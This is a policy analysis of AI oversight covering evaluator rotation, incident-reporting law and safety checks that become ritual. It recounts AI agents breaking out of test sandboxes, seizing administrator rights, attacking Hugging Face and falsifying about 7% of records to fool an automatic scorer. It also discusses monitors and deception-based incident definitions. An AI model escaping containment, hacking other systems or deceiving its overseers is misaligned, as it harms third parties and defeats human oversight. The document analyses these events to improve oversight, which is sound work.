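1 − 0.25 × 0.40 = 90%

Two people who talk throughout a review will make some of the same mistakes, so they should each write down their findings before comparing them.

The NRC has long used a version of this arrangement. It usually stations at least two resident inspectors at a nuclear plant and, to keep them objective, limits each to about seven years there. If their tours end in different years, one of them always knows the plant. But a new inspector still shares the agency's outlook, so rotation would have helped little at Davis-Besse, where the agency itself agreed to let the reactor keep running.

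### The few who review AI developers

A handful of organizations do much of the outside testing of advanced AI models. METR focuses on what AI agents can do on their own, and Apollo Research focuses on whether models deceive people. Britain's AISI tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking. These evaluators often return to the same companies. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, METR listed seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and monitoring systems, and three similar pieces of work on OpenAI.

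The evaluators depend on developers mainly for access, as the narrow terms of the 2026 investigation at OpenAI showed. AISI is government-funded, so it has no fees to lose, but it has also relied on companies' cooperation to test models before release.

Repeated access has not obviously made METR more lenient, since it criticized Anthropic's assessments of automated research in both May and November 2026. The first review may well have helped with the second, because METR could compare the two reports. But a year is a short time to become complacent, and in the Korean study, changing auditors helped only where the previous auditor had stayed for at least six years.

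Rotation also would not prevent habituation to misbehavior that different companies' models share. An accountant who changes clients leaves the old client's oddities behind, but an evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI will see much of the same misbehavior at both, and could get used to it without growing close to either one.

Rotating whole organizations looks impractical for now. The American audit board worried about industries with only one or two expert firms, and AI evaluation has the same problem. Evaluators specialize, so if METR had to stay away from Anthropic for several years, nobody else might be able to do the same work. Each replacement would also need to see the developer's secrets, which would give thieves another target.

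A five-year limit like the American one would not yet have affected METR, which became a separate organization only in late 2023. Developers release models every few months, so a limit on consecutive reviews would make more sense than a limit on years.

### Substitutes for changing organizations

Evaluators could rotate individuals without waiting for their field to grow. METR, for example, could limit each person to leading three reviews of the same developer in a row, and keep the previous leader on the team for one more review. It already names the authors of some reviews, so outsiders could check whether it followed the rule. The new leader would often be a close colleague of the old one, but in China that did no visible harm.

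Random assignment requires a pool of qualified evaluators and someone other than the developer to draw from it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can already demand an outside review and approves the reviewers, could run such a draw on a small scale. But the trust is part of Anthropic's governance, and a draw among three specialists would hardly be random. Draft US legislation would license AI auditors, which might eventually enlarge the pool.

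Pooled funding would probably achieve less than it did in Gujarat, because AI evaluators need access more than fees. Developers could instead agree in advance to admit any qualified evaluator on the same terms. An evaluator could then publish harsh findings without risking its next invitation. Pooled funding would still help train new evaluators, because rotation and random assignment can't work well without them.

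The most practical substitute is to have another organization repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, without revealing in advance which ones. If the evaluator had shaded ten results, the second organization would have about an 89% chance of re-testing at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). These checks should be easier for AI than for pollution, because emissions change from day to day, whereas a developer can keep a copy of a model for retesting. But models do not always give the same answer, so the second organization would have to repeat each test enough times to distinguish a shaded result from chance variation.

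The second reader doesn't need to be an AI specialist. An aviation or nuclear investigator would miss technical points, but wouldn't be used to AI agents breaking out of sandboxes and might ask why everyone else had become used to it. METR and Redwood have already worked together on two reviews at OpenAI. This brings in more people, but a second reader would have to reach a conclusion separately from the first.

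No major developer or AI law appears to require any form of rotation for outside reviewers. A developer could start, at almost no cost, by including in its next agreement with an evaluator a limit on how many reviews in a row the same person can lead.

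## What do governments now require of AI developers?

As of December 2026, California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety policy, and both California and the European Union require them to report certain serious incidents to the government. Similar rules in New York take effect on January 1, 2027. All three let developers choose their own alarm thresholds, and the state laws define incidents so narrowly that OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Stricter federal rules are still proposals.

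### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, makes a developer's own safety policy legally binding. Most of its duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These companies must publish and follow a policy that covers their risk thresholds, their safeguards and their use of outside assessors. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

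This strengthens criteria fixed in advance, because a developer can no longer legally ignore its own policy. But it can still change the policy. California gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification, whereas the comment period for a nuclear license change comes before the change. A developer that found on March 1 that a model had crossed a threshold could apparently raise the threshold that day, release the model, and publish its reasons on March 31. Anthropic's policy, unlike the law, allows no such delay.

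The law also punishes developers for breaking promises but not for making weak ones, which gives them a reason to promise less. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. The law probably had little to do with these changes, because the companies had other motives and a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue.

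California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This duty could matter more than incident reporting, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

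New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same rules for safety policies. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The state will also set up an office to carry out the law.

New York's reporting deadline is much better suited to catching habituation than California's. Under the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report from the moment it either decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. The deadline therefore starts even if staff have the facts but dismiss a familiar alert, whereas under California's rule they may never "discover" the incident.

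California and New York will not publish the reports they receive, but each must issue an anonymized annual summary, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. These summaries could become the first official record of AI incidents over time, but neither law requires a severity scale or any measure of how much work the agents did.

### Protection for staff who report

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or colleagues with power to act, about a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, update them monthly on what the company has done in response, and share the reports with its officers and directors every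 quarter.

Such a channel might have informed OpenAI's leaders of the message board, but only if the team that saw it in May had considered it a sign of catastrophe. Someone used to agents' odd behavior is unlikely to describe it that way. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own and doesn't require outside audits.

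### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models and allows larger fines. It applies to companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in Europe, and it presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American cutoff. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

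The Act states the duties broadly, and the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories promise to:

- write down in advance how they will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and go ahead only if they are
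- give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming it
- have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified
- promote a healthy attitude to risk among staff, for example by not retaliating against people who take concerns to the authorities

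The exception for developers that can't find an evaluator is understandable because there are so few evaluators, but it could excuse many developers. The code also leaves the definition of acceptable risk largely to the developer. But the AI Office, unlike California, sees the unredacted framework.

Signatories must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the reports must also include the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. California requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A chain of events would show an investigator which warnings came first.

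The Commission says reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It also wants developers to keep records continuously, because evidence of the events leading up to an incident is scattered and easily lost.

The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Their argument looks stronger for OpenAI's unreleased research model, which accounted for about 95% of the activity, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product.

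### What counts as an incident

California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident. So does a third state law, Illinois's SB 315, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It covers four kinds of event:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
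- **Catastrophe:** harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk."

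Only the deception category covers near misses. This was partly deliberate. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm." Under the weights category, a developer whose most dangerous model was stolen would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

A different weakness of the deception category is that the law doesn't specify a baseline for the increase in risk. The developer could compare the risk with its estimate from last week, its last published assessment or an older model. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and treats a rise of 25% as material. If each incident raises the estimate by 20% and the developer compares it only with the latest estimate, no incident is reportable, even though six of them would bring the estimate to about 3 in 1,000. If the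 developer used the original estimate as the baseline, the second incident would be reportable, because the risk would have risen by 44%.

Developers have less to report as they become more familiar with misbehavior by their AI agents. A developer that already expects its agents to break out of sandboxes learns little from another breakout, so it can honestly conclude that the incident demonstrates no *increase* in risk.

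The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives dated June 2, defines a critical safety incident as unauthorized access to a model's weights, a failure of its risk-mitigation measures, or loss of control. The definition doesn't require harm or a comparison with earlier risk, so a sandbox breakout would still count even if many had happened before.

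People can still grow lenient about what belongs on the list, especially because the draft doesn't define "loss of control." The government could also receive thousands of trivial reports and become habituated itself, because every user who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards has arguably caused a failure of risk mitigation. Requiring reports of a narrower event, such as an agent gaining administrator rights that nobody gave it, would work better.

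The EU mostly defines serious incidents by harm, but its threshold is far lower than that of the American catastrophe category. Under the AI Act, serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment is enough. The code's reporting schedule also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline. This seems to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, unless the research exemption applies.

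Arnold and Llerena want developers to report the events that would most change the public's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behavior and failures of safety or security. They point out that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive without an investigation, which makes deception a poor condition for filing a first report. But they also suggest that some events may matter less once people thoroughly understand them, which is how NASA reasoned about foam strikes. They would let a government agency revise the list of reportable events, which is safer than leaving it to developers. However, "unexpected" is a risky test for catching habituation because people stop being surprised by things they see often.

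*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* takes a broader approach, counting any event that caused or could have caused harm. That would include near misses, though someone would still have to judge whether an event could have caused harm.

### The Hugging Face break-in under two definitions

Three of the four categories in the state definition clearly don't fit the July 2026 incident, because nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth, deception, has several elements, and OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if it met all of them.

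The agents probably did use deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR and Redwood later found that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records. However, the deception was mostly aimed at the automatic scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not part of its "controls or monitoring."

SB 53 excludes a test only if it was designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question. OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, measured hacking skill, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI, so this element probably favors reporting. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but the wording is narrower than that.

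The hardest element of the state definition to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that it was testing its models because it already knew they were good at hacking. A critic could answer that about 700 agents joining an unauthorized attack was new and alarming. Both positions are reasonable, so it is unclear whether the best-known AI incident of the year meets the definition.

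The House draft gives a much clearer answer than state law does. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep off the internet got onto it and attacked another company. This was a failure of risk mitigation, and most people would also call it a loss of control. OpenAI might object that a sandbox protects a test and is not one of the *model's* risk-mitigation measures, but it would have stronger objections under state law.

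The draft would arguably have covered the warnings of June 27 and July 5 too. Whether a report could have helped depends on the deadline.

| What OpenAI knew | Due within 15 days | Due within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| June 27: agents had a message board and a route into the network | July 12 | June 30 |
| July 5: agents had taken over OpenAI's internal software store | July 20 | July 8 |
| July 20: its agents had broken into Hugging Face | August 4 | July 23 |

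The break-in began on July 11. Under the 15-day deadline in the House draft and California's law, OpenAI could have reported both early warnings on time but after the attack had started. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required both reports before the attack. A report wouldn't have stopped the test by itself, but writing one might have made somebody at OpenAI ask why the test was still running.

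State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was still strong but the work was not finished. In September, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called the agents' behavior a "warning shot" and asked AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The pact would be voluntary, although the legislators' states had already begun to regulate these companies.

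### Voluntary testing and a kill switch

The federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the result amounted to one. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1.

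Even if a government can force a company to withdraw a model, the company can't prepare for a threshold it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the threshold has drifted. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Members of Congress have proposed binding rules, including the bill for a cyber and AI review board. In late June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A month later, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

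The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system. Ignoring the order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

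Two features of the bill would help against habituation. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records so investigators could study them later. The company could ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review, and the request would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. The system would therefore stay off if officials did nothing, as with a reactor that no longer meets a limiting condition.

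Parts of the list of covered incidents are also good. It includes a model interfering with its own shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitor, even if no harm results. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI could say that its agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test. The government could reply that another company's servers were not part of the test, but a better bill would settle the question by ending the exemption as soon as an agent leaves the test environment. The text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI told the public what had happened.

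### Licensed auditors

The House draft with the better incident definition, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would also require large developers to hire a government-licensed auditor twice a year. The auditor could see unredacted records, inspect systems and question staff, giving it far more freedom than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. It would have to disclose any material limits on its work.

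Auditors would judge both whether a developer's policy was good enough and whether the developer followed it. The draft calls protection acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing the two is sensible, but it lets auditors accept more risk as models become more useful. A regulator could limit this by also setting a maximum acceptable risk, regardless of the benefits.

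The draft leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that would license the auditors. The rules must cover auditors' funding and independence from the AI industry, and the lead auditor must certify that the audit firm has no conflicts. But the developer would still choose its auditor and presumably pay for the audit, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The center could order a further audit to reproduce earlier findings. If it did so at random and without warning, these audits would be close to the re-checks that helped in Gujarat.

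The bill's auditing provisions don't require developers to rotate audit firms or the people who lead the audits. A five-year limit like the one for American audit partners would never take effect, because the audit rules would expire three years after the bill became law. The first audit would be due after a year, which leaves time for about five audits.

Auditors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had audited, except where willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity might attract new firms to a field that badly needs them. It would also give auditors one less reason to be careful, so the quality of audits would depend heavily on the center's willingness to revoke licenses.

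In exchange, the draft would temporarily ban state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. The ban would not affect state rules on models already in use, but it could override much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Like the audits, it would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. For incident reporting alone, the exchange might be worthwhile, although the draft keeps California's 15-day reporting deadline rather than New York's 72-hour one.

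U.S. Senator Mark Warner's draft *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* includes a form of rotation. Members of its proposed risk board could serve at most two three-year terms, and the chair only one two-year term. But the board would write tests and recommend good practice, so the limits would not apply to the people who review developers. The draft also defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" of harm, without giving a baseline for measuring the increase. Reports to its incident database would be voluntary.

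### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei proposed a law for leading developers in the November essay that announced Anthropic's training delay. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

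The objection is partly right. Hosting evaluators costs a small company a larger share of its budget than it costs Anthropic, and a company that drafts its own regulations is likely to favor practices it already follows. Congress could reduce the first problem by exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 does for many of its requirements. The objection applies less to the waiting period, because the companies with the strongest models would lose the most time. Anthropic's experimental wait is only 14 days.

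Evaluators based inside a company would see small anomalies that visitors miss, but they would also be most likely to get used to them. They would probably need much shorter terms than the NRC's resident inspectors because models change so quickly.

### The five defenses in law

The table compares the main legal texts with the five defenses. It treats the EU's code as a requirement where signatories have made a firm commitment. A regulator's own inquiry doesn't count as an independent investigation, because an accident board must also be able to examine the regulator.

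| Defense | California (in force) | New York (from January 2027) | EU Act and code (in force) | House draft with auditors (proposed) | Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | Required, but developers choose them | Required, but developers choose them | Required, but developers largely choose them | Required, and auditors judge them | Absent |
| Tracking of near misses and their severity | Required only for some deception | Required only for some deception | Required only for serious incidents | Required for listed events, without a severity trend | Required for some events outside tests, without a severity trend |
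| Treating small failures as warnings | Absent | Absent | Encouraged | Absent | Absent |
| Independent investigators | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent, though the center can order extra audits | Absent, though the department can investigate |
| Rotation of outside reviewers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

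## When does safety oversight turn into ritual?

Oversight has become a ritual when people still carry out every step but the result no longer depends on whether the system is safe. An inspector who signs every form, for example, will approve a dangerous aircraft as readily as a safe one. A law that requires an AI developer to write a safety policy can't easily make the staff use it.

All five defenses can turn into ritual. NASA discussed its launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters before each flight and waived it every time. Later inquiries found similar problems in the safety paperwork for a British military aircraft and in the audits at BP's refineries. AI developers' safety documents have a mixed record. At least one set of tests led a company to release a model under stricter safeguards, but half of METR's recent published checks on developers were reviews of reports that Anthropic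 had already written.

### How a check loses its purpose

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organizations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. When such a structure gets in the way, an organization can keep it on paper and let staff do the job differently, which the paper calls *decoupling*. Everyone then relies on a "logic of confidence", the assumption that colleagues are doing their jobs properly. Managers and outsiders inspect only lightly, because a close look would expose the gap between the formal structure and the actual work.

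Decoupling is most likely where results are hard to judge, as in schools and research and development units, which are among Meyer and Rowan's examples. AI safety fits this description well, because a developer can rarely prove that its precautions prevented a disaster. Meyer and Rowan did not accuse anyone of fraud or take a position on whether decoupling does harm overall. They thought that assuming good faith might even lead people to work harder.

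The accounting scholar Michael Power described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't check the work itself, so they check the organization's system for checking it. The organization learns to produce records that are easy to audit. For example, an auditor might confirm that every hospital ward has a procedure for reporting errors but not check whether anyone uses it. Power called such audits "rituals of verification".

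In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke described *fantasy documents*, plans for disasters that nobody knows how to handle. Clarke's examples included plans for cleaning up an enormous oil spill at sea and for evacuating Long Island after a reactor accident. Planners made these plans look workable by comparing the disaster to something more familiar. A developer's plan for recapturing an AI agent that has copied itself onto other companies' computers could also be a fantasy document, at least until someone rehearses it.

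*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes *safety work*, activities meant mainly to manage safety, from the *safety of work*, the prevention of injury. It argues that safety work is primarily a performance. Safety work may prevent injuries, but it also serves other purposes, such as showing outsiders that the organization takes safety seriously. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals often could not name an objective for their tasks. They concentrated on administration and on demonstrating safety, and found it difficult within their organizations to change physical conditions.

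None of these accounts depends on dishonest staff. A developer's safety team can therefore be sincere and hardworking and still be running a ritual.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a section with no fire suppression system. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the government's inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

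The Nimrod had a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced it to the aircraft's original manufacturers for several hundred thousand pounds. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. About 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

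Habituation had started much earlier, when the Nimrod fleet leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without causing alarm. Haddon-Cave calls this a normalization of deviance. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes a passage of his review saying that people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork, and completing it gave everyone another reason not to worry.

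Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. He made this judgment in hindsight, but it is plausible because fuel in the bay was close to pipes as hot as 400 degrees.

A witness told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in Britain that safety auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 crash of an RAF Nimrod, found that some safety cases in military aviation gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and that some were long mainly to justify the consultants' invoices. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, now reproduces his list of shortcomings in its guide for inspectors.

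### Injury rates at Texas City

An accurate safety statistic can mislead people as badly as an empty document. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the company funded a panel led by former U.S. secretary of state James Baker to review all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had mainly used injury rates to judge *process safety*, the prevention of explosions, fires and leaks. BP had substantially reduced injuries from accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes, and mistook this for evidence that it was also controlling the larger dangers.

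Injury rates are a very poor measure of the risk of rare explosions. Suppose a refinery has 40 ordinary injuries a year and a 1-in-500 yearly chance of an explosion that would injure 180 people. On average, explosions add 180 ÷ 500, or 0.36, injuries a year. If the chance of an explosion triples, the average total rises from 40.36 to 41.08. Nobody would notice that increase, and a campaign against falls could easily outweigh it.

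BP tracked some figures relevant to explosions but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied. It also combined data as reports moved up the company, so the formal reports to the head of its refining business no longer showed each refinery separately.

BP's process safety audits mostly checked whether required systems existed and complied with the law. The panel saw little sign that BP used the audits to find out whether those systems worked. Auditors reported some of the same faults repeatedly, especially overdue equipment inspections, which suggests that BP had not fixed the causes. Headquarters had also overloaded staff with well-meant programs, which the panel thought might have made the refineries less safe. A new check can weaken old ones by taking time people need to do them properly.

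The panel's job was to assess BP's safety culture and management, not to explain the explosion, so its findings don't prove that better audits would have prevented it.

### What safety audits miss

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) searched 44 major accident reports for statements about what safety audits could have done differently, and identified nine ways audits failed. All the reports were about accidents, so the study can't show how often audits prevent them. Missed warnings are also much easier for investigators to recognize after an accident than they were for auditors before it.

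According to Peter Bateman in the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, Hutchinson has also found that audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that precede a disaster and served more as a source of comfort. If so, they may be worse than no audit, because a manager who has just received a clean report is less likely to take the next small failure seriously.

Even a good audit achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. Hald, Gillespie and Reader (2025), in *Problems in dealing with problems*, argue that researchers have paid much more attention to how an organization's culture causes problems than to how it stops people from correcting them. BP is an example of the second difficulty. Its auditors repeatedly found overdue inspections, so better detection would not have helped.

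### Four tests for a ritual

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any safety check.

A check that has never blocked, delayed or changed anything is suspect only after it has had enough chances to do so. If 5% of AI models ought to fail, a perfect check would still pass ten in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The chance of an unbroken run of passes drops below 5% only at 59 models, and most developers don't release that many advanced models. A good check may also have nothing to stop because engineers fix faults before the review.

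*Does the review find faults planted on purpose?* Planting faults gives an answer much sooner. Suppose a manager secretly adds ten faults to the material under review. A reviewer who catches 80% of faults will find at least six of them about 97% of the time, while one who catches 20% will find that many less than 1% of the time. The main limitation is that people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

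One sign that a safety check has become a ritual is that its findings don't change decisions. Someone should be able to list each finding, who was responsible for addressing it, and what they changed. Rewriting a document doesn't count as a change if the fault was in the system. If the same finding returns year after year, the check may be working, but the organization isn't fixing the problem.

*Could its author have written the opposite conclusion?* Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases set out to argue that an aircraft was safe, so they almost always concluded that it was. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a system is safe, and that the author would certainly call a safe system safe. If the author would also call a dangerous system safe 90% of the time, a favorable report raises the reader's confidence only to

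0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 82%

If the author would make that mistake only 10% of the time, the same report raises it to about 98%. The two reports could be identical word for word, so a reader also needs to know who paid the author, whether they have ever written an unfavorable report, and what evidence would have led to one.

Vague claims fail this fourth test, whoever makes them. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies promise their models will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, but do not define one or state how small the chance must be. No test result could clearly contradict such a promise. In traditional safety engineering, by contrast, equipment at the strictest standard may fail no more than 0.01% of the times it is needed. Writing mainly about military AI, Khlaaf and Myers West warned that documents with such promises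 could lead officials to approve systems with only "a veneer of safety". They also dismissed as speculative the risk of AI systems undermining their developers' controls. The incidents of 2026 have made that view outdated, but the objection to vague claims still holds.

### System cards, risk reports and outside reviews

In May 2025, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 led the company to release it under stricter safeguards than any earlier model, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic also disclosed in the model's system card that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version because it behaved deceptively.

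Anthropic's August 2026 risk report seems to have had much less effect. It came out after the company had begun using the models it covered, so it could not have affected the decision to use them. It was less reassuring than the previous report, but Anthropic is not known to have restricted any model as a result. That doesn't make the report a ritual, because if the risk was low, as METR agreed it was for automated research, there may have been nothing to restrict.

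The people preparing the February 2026 risk report failed an accidental version of the planted-fault test when none of them noticed that the bioweapon filters were off for contractors. But Anthropic later corrected the report, which it probably wouldn't have done if nobody took the report seriously.

Outside reviews also differ in what they can stop, as METR's ten recent checks on Anthropic and OpenAI show.

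| Type of work | Number | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | 5 | Correct the company's reasoning, usually after the models are in use |
| Evaluations of a model before release | 2 | Delay the release, if the developer agrees |
| Attacks on a company's monitoring of its agents | 2 | Find misbehavior that the monitors would miss |
| Review of a company's test methods | 1 | Improve the tests before anyone relies on them |

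The attacks on monitoring are closest to planting faults, and both revealed new weaknesses. METR's reviews of the risk reports pass the fourth test because METR has criticized Anthropic's reasoning more than once. The methods review concerned gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. METR published details of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, so outsiders can see what the advice changed. Every review could include these details with little extra work.

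A safety check can work as intended and still miss a problem outside its scope. METR published the summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, the same day that OpenAI's agents took administrator rights over Artifactory. Agents running on Sol later joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR was evaluating a model before its release, not the security of OpenAI's test environment, which no outside reviewer is known to have been checking.

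### The case for routine paperwork

Defenders of routine documentation reply that even dull documents create a record outsiders can check. The Nimrod safety case did not protect the crew, but Haddon-Cave later used it to establish how many risks had been left open. Nearly half of the incidents in METR's 2026 collection came from Anthropic's published documents. Because the February risk report put a conclusion about biological risk in writing, outsiders could compare that conclusion with the later correction.

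This is a good argument for writing things down and publishing them. Haddon-Cave himself considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. But a record helps only if it includes facts the organization would have preferred to leave out and someone outside has the time and access to read it. It may also help too late, as it did for the Nimrod.

A developer can keep a document that takes little effort to maintain and has never stopped anything, as long as nobody counts it as a safeguard. It becomes dangerous when a manager relaxes another precaution because the document exists.

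### Surprise checks, drills and fewer documents

Surprise checks have the best evidence. They were part of the package that made Gujarat's auditors more honest, although their separate effect is unknown. An AI developer could switch off one safeguard in a sealed copy of its system and see whether the people preparing the next risk report noticed. One senior official would have to know about the test so that nobody published the wrong conclusion.

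Drills could test the staff who respond to alerts. OpenAI, for example, could stage a severe alert without warning and see whether staff followed its rule to pause by default. METR's attacks are evidence that staged misbehavior exposes weak monitors, but they don't show that drills keep people alert. Too many drills could make staff less alert. If 90 of every 100 severe alerts were drills, staff would learn to assume that the next one was too. Drills should be much rarer than real alerts, and staff should have to pause the activity before anyone tells them whether the alert is real.

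Removing useless steps is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is weaker. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to rename safety cases "risk cases", make them short and readable, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he reported that the government had accepted almost all of his review's 84 recommendations, but acceptance does not show that flying became safer. He also cited Hans Monderman, a Dutch traffic expert who found that accidents fell after confusing road signs were removed. That finding may not apply to the Nimrod, because drivers can see the hazards on a street, but the aircraft's crews could not see into the bay where the fire started.

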